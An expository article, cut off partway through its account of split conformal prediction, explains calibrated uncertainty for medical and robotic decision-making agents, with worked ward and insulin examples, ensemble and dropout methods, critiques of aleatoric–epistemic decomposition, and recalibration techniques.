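# Calibrated uncertainty in decision-making agents for medicine and robotics

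## What calibrated uncertainty is, and the claim made for it

A model's uncertainty is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to events match how often those events happen. If a weather service gives rain a 70% chance on many days, and it rains on about 70% of them, its forecasts are calibrated. Statisticians and meteorologists have used the idea for decades to judge forecasts. Engineers now apply it to computer systems that act on their own predictions, such as those that recommend a drug dose or move a robot arm.

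A decision-making agent needs an estimate of how far off its best guess could be. Suppose an insulin-dosing system predicts that a certain dose will bring a patient's blood glucose to 110 milligrams per decilitre, and that its errors follow a bell curve. Hypoglycaemia begins below 70. If the standard deviation of the errors is 10, the chance of ending up below 70 is about 1 in 30,000, and the full dose is reasonable. If it is 30, the chance is about 9%, and a smaller dose followed by another measurement looks wiser. Similarly, suppose a robot arm is reaching past a glass and its vision software estimates the gap at 5 centimetres. The arm can keep its speed if that estimate is accurate to within half a centimetre, but it should slow down, swing wider or wait for a second image if the error could be 6 centimetres.

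The best guess is the same in both versions of each case, but the right action differs, so the spread has to be right as well. A dosing system that reports a standard deviation of 10 when the true one is 30 will recommend the full dose to the patient who should have had the smaller one.

### Agents and their two kinds of uncertainty

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Designers define success with a reward, a number that scores each step, such as plus one if the patient survives or minus one if the gripper hits the glass. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for learning a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

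The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function r(s, a) and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. Researchers often model sepsis treatment this way. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, describe sepsis as a disparate range of life-threatening organ dysfunctions. In such a model, the state might include blood pressure and laboratory values, the actions would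 be doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the reward would depend on survival.

Nobody knows the true transition function of a human body, or of a robot hand touching a wet glass. A model-based agent therefore learns an approximation, called a transition model, from past experience and uses it to plan. A probabilistic transition model represents uncertainty by giving a distribution over next states instead of a single one.

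Uncertainty has two origins, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as noise in the sensors or in the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine how the system works, and it should vanish with unlimited data. In the insulin case, the patient may or may not eat a biscuit an hour after the injection, and more records of the same kind will not settle which, though a new measurement such as a food diary might. But if the training records included only a handful of patients with kidney disease, the model's uncertainty about the next such patient is epistemic, and more records would reduce it. An agent can sometimes remove epistemic uncertainty by gathering data or asking someone who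 knows more, but it can only leave a margin for aleatoric uncertainty.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal definition for a transition model. Write T̂ for the learned model. When the states are discrete, T̂ is calibrated if

P( S′ = s′ | T̂(S′ = s′ | S, A) = p ) = p

for every state s′ and every probability p. In words: collect all the occasions on which the model gave some event a probability of 0.8, and the event should have happened on about 80% of them. For a continuous quantity such as blood pressure the definition uses quantiles. The outcome should fall below the model's 90% quantile in 90% of cases, below its 50% quantile in half of them, and so on for every level.

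The quantile version is weaker than it looks because it averages over all forecasts. Suppose a model gives half its patients narrow 90% intervals, which contain the truth 81% of the time, and the other half wide ones, which contain it 99% of the time. Overall the intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, but a doctor should not rely on that figure for a patient with a narrow interval. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) therefore uses a stricter requirement, distribution calibration, which says that outcomes must match the forecast among the cases that received it. For yes-or-no events, this is the 80% rule above.

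Even the strict version describes groups of cases, not individual patients, and a model can satisfy it while being useless. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate overnight. Forecast A gives every patient a 10% risk. Forecast B gives 20 patients a 40% risk, and 8 of them deteriorate; it gives the other 80 a 2.5% risk, and 2 of them deteriorate. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but Forecast A only repeats the average rate for every patient. Kuleshov and Deshpande likewise point out that a classifier that always outputs the average rate ignores everything known about the individual case.

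Forecast B is sharper than forecast A, meaning that its predictions are further from the average rate and closer to certainty. A related quality is discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will deteriorate above those who will not. It is often measured by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who stays stable, with ties counting as half. Forecast A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and forecast B scores 0.83.

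The two forecasts lead to different treatment decisions. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose risk is above 20%. That rule makes sense if the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is four times the harm of treating one who doesn't, because the expected benefit and harm are then equal at a risk of 20%. Under forecast A, no patient's risk is above 20%, so the hospital treats no one. Under forecast B, it treats 20 patients, including 8 of the 10 who will deteriorate and 12 who don't need treatment. With 4 units of benefit for each of the 8 and 1 unit of harm for each of the 12, the result is 20 units better than treating no one. Treating all 100 patients would be 50 units worse than treating no one.

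A third forecast, C, shows the effect of miscalibration. It lowers the 20 patients that B put at 40% to 15% and leaves the other 80 at 2.5%. C ranks patients exactly as well as B does, but the hospital, following its rule, treats nobody.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk given to the patients | 10% to all 100 | 40% to 20, 2.5% to 80 | 15% to 20, 2.5% to 80 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
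| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.0675 | 0.08 |
| Patients treated above 20% risk | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Deteriorating patients reached | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Three tools for checking calibration recur in this field. The first, the reliability curve, plots observed frequency against stated probability, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Forecast A has one point, at 10% on both axes. Forecast B has two points, both on the diagonal. In forecast C, the group given 15% is far above the diagonal, at an observed frequency of 40%. For continuous outcomes, Malik and colleagues choose a series of probability levels and plot the share of outcomes that fell below the model's quantile at each level. They advise drawing the curve with data not used to train or correct the model, since overfitting would otherwise stay hidden.

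Expected calibration error summarizes the reliability curve in one number. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. For forecast C that gives 20/100 × 0.25, or 0.05. The measure has two weaknesses. Its value depends on where the analyst draws the bins, because forecasts that are too high and too low within one bin cancel out. It also gives A and B the same perfect score of zero. Malik and colleagues instead add up the squared gaps at each chosen level and call the sum calibration loss. Its values are not comparable with those of expected calibration error.

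The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Under forecast A, each of the 10 patients who deteriorate contributes 0.9² = 0.81 and each of the other 90 contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 9 and an average of 0.09. Under forecast B, the total is 6.75 and the average is 0.0675.

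The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Any such score splits into a part for calibration, a part for sharpness and a part that no forecaster can change. Here the fixed part is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the unavoidable variation when one patient in ten deteriorates. Forecast B's score is 0.0225 lower than this because it separates a group with a 40% rate of deterioration from a group with a 2.5% rate. Forecast C gets the same reduction because it divides the patients into the same two groups, but its wrong probability for one group adds 0.0125.

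Malik and colleagues argue that for a planning agent it is "much better to be calibrated than sharp", because planning depends on expected rewards and a calibrated model gets expectations right on average. The ward example supports this only in part, because calibration is most useful in a model that already discriminates. Forecast A is calibrated and forecast C is not, yet C has the better Brier score, and neither leads to any patient being treated. C is also easy to repair, since relabelling its 15% as 40% turns it into forecast B. Relabelling cannot make A separate the patients, because A gave them all the same number.

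Malik and colleagues also accept that badly calibrated forecasts may still work if they lead the agent to rank its possible actions correctly. This is true, but ranking patients correctly is not enough. Forecast C does so and still puts "do not treat" above "treat" for 20 people for whom treatment was the better choice. When a rule compares a probability with a fixed threshold, the probability itself has to be right, at least near the threshold.

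Whichever of these measures is used, one ward of 100 patients is too few to establish that forecast B is calibrated. If the true risk in the group of 20 is 40%, the number who deteriorate will fall between 4 and 12 about 96% of the time, so an observed rate of 20% or 60% would not prove miscalibration. Checking calibration takes many cases, and it takes the most for rare and dangerous events, where calibration matters most in medicine and robotics.

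### The claim of 2019

Malik and colleagues open their paper by saying that probabilistic methods "have been used to improve the safety, interpretability ..." in several domains. For medicine, they cite Saria's *Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning* (2018). For robotics, they cite Chua and colleagues, as well as *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* by Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018). For operations research, they cite a 1997 paper about managing a retailer's stock.

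The sentence is loosely worded. It refers to probabilistic methods in general, and calibrated methods are a small part of these. "Used to improve" could equally mean that improvement was the purpose or that it was the result. The citations are attached to the domains, so a reader cannot tell which work is meant to support the claims about safety, interpretability or performance.

The medical citation gives the claim the weakest support. Saria's two-page article in *Nature Medicine* has a one-sentence abstract, which describes using reinforcement learning on two large databases of intensive-care records to find individual treatment strategies for low blood pressure in sepsis. By that description it is not a study of calibration, and the abstract reports no gain in safety or interpretability from probabilities of any kind. Saria is apparently commenting on *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician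 learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), from the same volume of the journal. That paper does describe its system's decisions as "clinically interpretable". In slides for a conference talk in June 2019, Malik and colleagues listed Saria under medicine, next to diagnosis, risk prediction and treatment recommendation. Their citation for safety was 2017 work by Berkenkamp and colleagues on reinforcement learning with stability guarantees.

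The robotics citations offer much stronger evidence, but of performance rather than safety. Chua and colleagues report that their agent matched the final performance of leading methods on several benchmark control tasks while needing far less experience. In a task where a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" learns to run, it used 8 times fewer samples than one rival algorithm and 125 times fewer than another. Buckman and colleagues report a tenfold gain in sample efficiency on continuous-control benchmarks over methods that learn without a transition model. Their agent relies on its learned model only as far ahead as its uncertainty estimates justify. A robot that learns from fewer trials will probably break fewer things while it learns, but these headline results measure reward and sample counts, not collisions or injuries.

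Malik and colleagues give a reason to expect calibration to be linked to safety. An agent may judge its next move acceptable because the 90% interval for the next state lies inside a safe region. If the interval contains the next state only 70% of the time, the agent's chance of leaving the safe region is up to 30%, rather than the 10% it allowed for. They present this argument as an extension of their work, with no experiment to support it. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because safety also requires a policy that responds to the risk. An agent that correctly puts the chance of a collision at 30% will still go ahead if its reward for speed outweighs the expected penalty for a collision.

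Interpretability is harder to assess because the word covers both knowing how far to trust an output and knowing why the system produced it. Engineers who certify safety-critical machines tend to keep these apart. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, chiefly with transport in mind. It listed uncertainty and explainability as two of its main topics, and found that researchers mostly studied the main topics separately. When it describes a Franco-Canadian research project on dependable machine learning, it explains interpretability in the "why" sense, as making a system's decisions understandable and explainable.

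Calibration directly affects only trust. If a nurse knows that forecast B is calibrated and sees 40% beside a patient's name, she knows that about four in ten patients with that forecast get worse. She does not know whether the number came from the patient's breathing rate, a blood test or a quirk in how the hospital records its data. Forecast C could come from a paper scorecard that adds up three visible measurements, so that anyone on the ward could see why a patient scored 15%, and the figure would still be 25 points too low.

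Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts comes slightly closer to explaining a recommendation. If the system can report that it is uncertain about a patient because its data include few similar cases, the doctor learns why it is uncertain and can sensibly give more weight to her own judgement, but she still doesn't know why it recommended that dose.

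## How a model estimates its own uncertainty

A neural network that predicts a quantity such as blood glucose normally returns one number, with no indication of how far off it might be. A network that chooses between classes does return probabilities, but deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top answer, according to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021). Engineers have several ways to get a better estimate of uncertainty, but none guarantees calibration, so the result usually needs the correction described in the next section.

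### Predicting the variance

The simplest change is to give the network a second output. For each input x it then returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and engineers train it to minimise

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)),

where y is the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose a glucose prediction misses by 20 milligrams per decilitre. A standard deviation of 10 gives a loss of 4.30, because the second term is large. A standard deviation of 40 gives 3.81, because the first term is large. The minimum, 3.50, is at 20, the size of the actual miss. Over thousands of records the network learns to output a large variance for the kinds of patients whose glucose is erratic.

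Predicting a variance adds almost no computation, since it still takes only one network and one run. But the variance reflects scatter among the training records, so it covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and training doesn't constrain it for patients unlike any in the records. If the records include nobody with kidney disease, the network may give a patient who has it a standard deviation of 10 because that was typical of everyone else.

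### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process deals with unfamiliar cases directly, because its variance grows with distance from the training examples. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two inputs from 1 (identical) down to nearly 0 (far apart). For training inputs Z, the variance at a new input z is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where K holds the similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data arrive, and the second is the amount that the training examples remove. With a Gaussian kernel, a single training example and almost no noise, the variance is close to 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale and 0.98 at two. The length scale is the engineer's setting for how quickly similarity fades.

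The exact calculation factorises a matrix with one row per training example, so the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. Images pose a second problem, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same scene. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) avoids this second problem by applying the formula to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained robot policy computes internally for each observation. Fitting takes well under a second for about 1,500 examples and leaves the policy unchanged. Other methods use the same embeddings but measure the distance to the nearest training example or to the centre of the training data.

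Such scores can fail in two ways. The network may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, which makes the distance misleadingly small. Researchers call this feature collapse. The score may also flag an unfamiliar scene that the robot can handle. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested two monitors that flag unfamiliar observations, in simulation and on a real arm. The monitors raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs, compared with 19% for a monitor based on disagreement between policies.

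### Ensembles and dropout

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, estimate uncertainty from how much several networks disagree. An engineer trains the networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and averages their outputs to get the prediction. The networks may disagree where the data don't determine the answer, but should otherwise agree.

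An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. The networks can also agree on the same wrong answer. In medical imaging, developers often reuse the networks left over from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that these networks may disagree because some of them were never trained on a rare structure, even though the full data set includes it.

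Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, remains in use because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network T times and treats the T outputs like those of an ensemble. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that uses this method.

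Dropout's weakness is that its estimates depend heavily on settings. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, varied the share of units switched off from 20% to 60% and found that the uncertainty generally rose in proportion, so the size of the estimate is partly the engineer's choice. The estimates levelled off after 20 to 30 runs. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also found little gain beyond that number. It reports that dropout tends to mark large areas of an image as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

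### Separating noise from ignorance

An ensemble can divide its uncertainty into two parts. The usual measure is entropy, which for an event of probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part. The remainder comes from disagreement between members, and the standard method treats it as the epistemic part. Take a three-member ensemble that estimates the risk of deterioration for two patients, X and Y:

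| | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.971 | 0.313 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.658 |

An agent that uses only the average must treat these patients alike. With the ward example's 4 units of benefit for a patient who needs treatment and 1 unit of harm for one who doesn't, treating either patient is worth 2 units on average. For patient X, the members all give the same number, so finding out which one is right would change nothing, and the agent should treat without further testing. For patient Y, if the members are equally credible, there is a one-in-three chance that the true risk is zero and treatment would only do harm. A test that showed which member is right would prevent a third of a unit of harm on average, so the agent should order it if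 its drawbacks amount to less than that.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes a similar split for continuous outcomes, in which the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose three networks predict a glucose of 90, 110 and 130 after a dose, each with a standard deviation of 10. The noise contributes a variance of 100, and the disagreement between the networks contributes about 267. The predicted chance that glucose falls below 70 is about 1 in 130, compared with about 1 in 30,000 if all three had predicted 110. Chua and colleagues build their transition model from networks of this kind. However, variance can mislead when the outcomes form two clusters. If half the plausible paths for a robot arm pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, their mean path goes through the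 glass.

### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Language models produce text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. Some robot policies do the same with small movements. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) turns these probabilities into uncertainty scores for a robot by taking, for each joint, either −log p, where p is the probability of the chosen movement, or the entropy over all the movements the joint could make.

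Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they are available only if the model's owner releases them. In free text, they reflect the choice of wording as well as the model's belief. For example, a model might give "heart attack" a probability of 0.5 and "myocardial infarction" 0.4. Both terms mean the same diagnosis, so the model's probability for that diagnosis is 0.9, although its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.5.

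Semantic entropy measures uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers amount to pulmonary embolism and three to pneumonia, the simplest version of the score is the binary entropy H(0.7), or 0.88 bits. This method takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of zero, which indicates no uncertainty.

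The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images by asking for a percentage, for three guesses with a probability each, or for a verbal expression of confidence, which the researchers converted into a number. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes stated confidence as the most practical option for deployment because it needs no access to the model's internals, but reports that it is poorly calibrated without further training.

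Researchers disagree about which of these signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies favouring each of stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers. It also shows that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

Estimating uncertainty is harder still on long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used token-based scores and stated confidence to predict whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 would fail at simulated customer-service jobs. The chance that a score ranked a failed job as less certain than a successful one ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results were no more encouraging in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026), which followed four models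 through tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This evidence comes from office-style tasks, so it bears only indirectly on treatment or robot control.

### Recent comparisons in medicine and robotics

Older studies mostly favoured ensembles over dropout. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises several such comparisons, including one from 2022 in which ensembles best separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Recent medical results are less clear-cut.

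Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared dropout with 30 runs, an ensemble of five networks and a combination of the two. Each system outlined a brain tumour on MRI scans and predicted its grade and two genetic markers, *IDH* mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion. The test set had 236 patients, some with missing labels. The figures below give the chance that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a correct one.

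| Task | Dropout | Ensemble | Combined | Dropout, epistemic part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IDH* mutation | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Tumour grade | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Tumour outline | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The differences between methods are small compared with the margins of error. For tumour grade, the 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.84 for dropout and 0.73 to 0.86 for the ensemble. The researchers apparently chose the dropout rate using results from the same test patients, which may slightly inflate dropout's scores. The last column shows that the epistemic part alone was clearly worse than the total uncertainty at spotting errors in co-deletion, so a hospital that wants to know which predictions to double-check should probably use the total.

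Rankings also change from one data set to another. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared ensembles with test-time augmentation, which runs one network on slightly altered copies of an image. Ensembles were significantly better on two data sets, worse on one and no different on a fourth. Even among retinal photographs, they did better on one set and worse on another.

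Even when two methods rank cases similarly, their uncertainty values may not be comparable. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found a mean epistemic uncertainty of 0.002 with dropout and 0.013 with an ensemble on breast ultrasound. A hospital that switched methods but kept its old alarm threshold would get a very different number of alarms.

In robotics, ensembles have had to adapt to a new kind of policy. Many recent vision-language-action models don't output movement tokens. They start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a movement. Römer and colleagues train two copies of such a policy and compare their adjustments, v₁ and v₂, at each stage s between 0 (noise) and 1 (finished movement). Their score averages

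s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the steps. With this weighting, the score approximates a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Across ten simulated household tasks, those with higher uncertainty tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation, with the sign reversed so that 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for the smallest of three policies and 0.53 and 0.44 for the others. The correlation for the next-best uncertainty score was 0.05 to 0.17 lower. On a real robot arm, an ensemble of two policies detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 73% and took 1.53 times as long per decision as the policy alone. An ensemble of four reached 78% and took 2.48 times as long.

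Keller and colleagues repeated the simulated test and found that a second policy may be unnecessary. Gaussian-process variance on one policy's embeddings reached a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the two-policy ensemble and −0.09 for the entropy of the language tokens. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of processor time instead of 38.8.

A control weakens both results, because counting how many demonstrations of each task the policy had trained on gave a correlation of 0.82. This suggests that a score can do well on the test mostly by recognising which tasks are new. That is useful, but a robot also needs to tell a risky attempt at a familiar task from a safe one. Within tasks, the chance of ranking a failure as more uncertain than a success was 0.55 for the ensemble and 0.57 to 0.61 for the Gaussian-process scores. These values are low partly because 44% of the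 variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed at the start could predict.

Both robotics teams call this correlation "calibration", but it is closer to what the previous section called discrimination. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, and none of the scores is a probability of failure.

### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

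The entropy split is still standard practice, according to *probly* (2026), but critics have disputed it for years. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argued that the epistemic part measures divergence between models rather than ignorance. For Patient X, three networks that all output 0.6 may have learned that 60% of such patients deteriorate, or they may have learned nothing useful and fallen back on the same guess. The epistemic part is zero in both cases, so the advice against gathering more knowledge is reliable only if the ensemble is.

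*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested many estimators on two image-classification data sets and found that their estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were highly correlated. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) built an artificial example in which dropout underestimated epistemic uncertainty wherever the noise was high. In medicine, this could understate a model's lack of knowledge about the patients whose outcomes vary most.

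Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to arithmetic in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If an ensemble has three members and no aleatoric uncertainty, every member must output 0 or 1. Their average can then only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the epistemic part must be either 0 or 0.918 bits. For N members and two possible outcomes, they prove that similar restrictions can apply until the aleatoric part reaches 1/N bits. Patient Y's aleatoric part is 0.313 bits with three members, just below the threshold of 1/3.

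The restriction matters most for confident models. If two members put a risk at 0 and the third at 1%, their disagreement, which is the epistemic part, accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.032 bits of total uncertainty. That is the largest share possible for three predictions with the same average. Larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their image classifiers from 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share fell to about 20%. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at flagging images from classes missing from the training data, although the epistemic part is meant to detect them. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but required more computation.

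*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. It proves that some of this uncertainty survives any amount of data of the same kind but disappears after one observation of another kind. For instance, if every patient in a hospital's records who received drug A also received drug B, a million more such records would not show which drug worked, but a trial of A alone could. An agent therefore needs to know what kind of information to gather, which it can't determine from an uncertainty estimate of 0.66 bits.

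Defenders of the distinction mostly propose building the separation into the model instead of calculating it afterwards. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind its own parameters, training the epistemic part on reducible prediction error and the aleatoric part on persistent disagreement over the correct label. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without hurting accuracy. The method requires training data that show where labels are ambiguous, such as several doctors' readings of the same scan. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) takes a middle position, that users can trust epistemic estimates locally if the estimates meet a stricter condition than ordinary calibration. The condition covers the spread of the model's possible probabilities as well as their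 average. Checking it will be difficult in medicine, because nobody observes an individual patient's true risk.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concedes in its critique that an impure epistemic estimate can still help an agent decide what to learn next. Keller and colleagues used several scores to choose 75 requests for new demonstrations for their simulated robot. Its success rate rose to between 62% and 66% with the epistemic scores, compared with 55% with random requests. They did not test the simpler rule of asking for whichever task had the fewest demonstrations, which might have worked about as well, given how well the plain count did in their other test.

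## How uncertainty estimates are corrected

Training tends to make a network overconfident. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training records correctly, training can still lower the loss by moving the probabilities of the right answers closer to 100%. On new patients the network makes more mistakes, but its probabilities stay about as high. The form of the model can also cause miscalibration. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that a network that describes every forecast as a bell curve will be miscalibrated if real outcomes follow some other shape.

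The usual correction is recalibration, which adjusts the network's predicted probabilities after training and leaves the network itself unchanged. An engineer compares the network's predictions with the outcomes on cases held out from training, then fits a function R that converts each predicted probability into the observed frequency. If patients given a 15% risk of deteriorating do so 40% of the time, R(0.15) should be 0.40. Recalibration methods differ mainly in the shapes they allow R to take.

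### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, introduced in 1999, corrects a probability p using an S-shaped curve. It computes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. The engineer chooses a and b to fit the held-out cases.

Temperature scaling has one setting, the temperature T. It divides the log-odds by T or, in a network with several classes, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%. The most probable answer stays the same.

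Isotonic regression assumes only that R never decreases. It sorts the held-out cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency rises from each group to the next, which makes R a step function.

The choice of correction method can matter a lot for forecast C from the ward example, which was right about its 2.5% group but should have given its 15% group 40%. Temperature scaling cannot correct this forecast, because a temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. A temperature that raised 15% to 40% would also raise 2.5% to about 30%. Platt scaling with a = 1.69 and b = 2.53 gives the right probability for both groups, and isotonic regression can do the same. But isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve, so it needs more data. With only 20 held-out patients in the 15% group, the observed rate it fits might be far from 40%.

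### Quantile recalibration

A robot's transition model predicts positions and forces, and a dosing system predicts glucose, so both need a correction that works for continuous quantities. Kuleshov and colleagues adapted Platt scaling to provide one. Their method starts from the forecast's cumulative distribution F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome will be y or lower.

1. For each held-out case, compute F(y) at the outcome y that actually occurred. An outcome exactly at the predicted median gives 0.5.
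2. For each level p between 0 and 1, find the share of cases whose value from step 1 was p or lower. In a calibrated model this share is p.
3. Fit a curve R through these points, preferably with isotonic regression.
4. For each new case, replace F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% quantile, step 4 relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. The same steps would correct the insulin system that reported a standard deviation of 10 when the true one was 30. That system gave a 1 in 30,000 chance that the outcome would fall at or below a certain level. In 1,000 held-out cases with the same fault, about 91 outcomes would fall at or below the level given that chance, so R would change the predicted probability from 1 in 30,000 to 9%.

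The researchers tested the method on eight public data sets of 194 to 8,192 examples. They measured error using the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For a neural network with dropout, the error fell on all eight data sets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017, and was always lower than that of an uncorrected ensemble of five networks. For a Bayesian linear model, the error fell on six data sets and rose slightly on two. On a harder task, estimating the distance to each point in a photograph, the error fell from 0.055 to 0.024.

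In these experiments, the researchers fitted R on the network's own training data and saw no significant overfitting, although they recommend using a separate set. Reusing the training data would be risky with a network that fits it almost perfectly, because the errors on that data would be too small to reveal the overconfidence.

Quantile recalibration also applies the same curve to every forecast. In the earlier example, a model's 90% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time for half the patients and 99% for the other half. The overall share is 90%, so the method would leave both groups' intervals unchanged. Kuleshov and Deshpande address this by giving R features of each forecast, such as its variance or several of its quantiles. Their R is a small network that learns to predict the outcome's distribution from these features, so it can widen one group's intervals and narrow the other's.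 This network probably needs more held-out data than a single curve does.

### Conformal prediction

These corrections become accurate as held-out data accumulate, but they give no guarantee for any particular number of cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, gives such a guarantee, but it outputs a set of possible answers without a probability for each. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

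1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the answer.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in each of n held-out cases, called the calibration set.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For each new case, output every answer whose score is q or lower.

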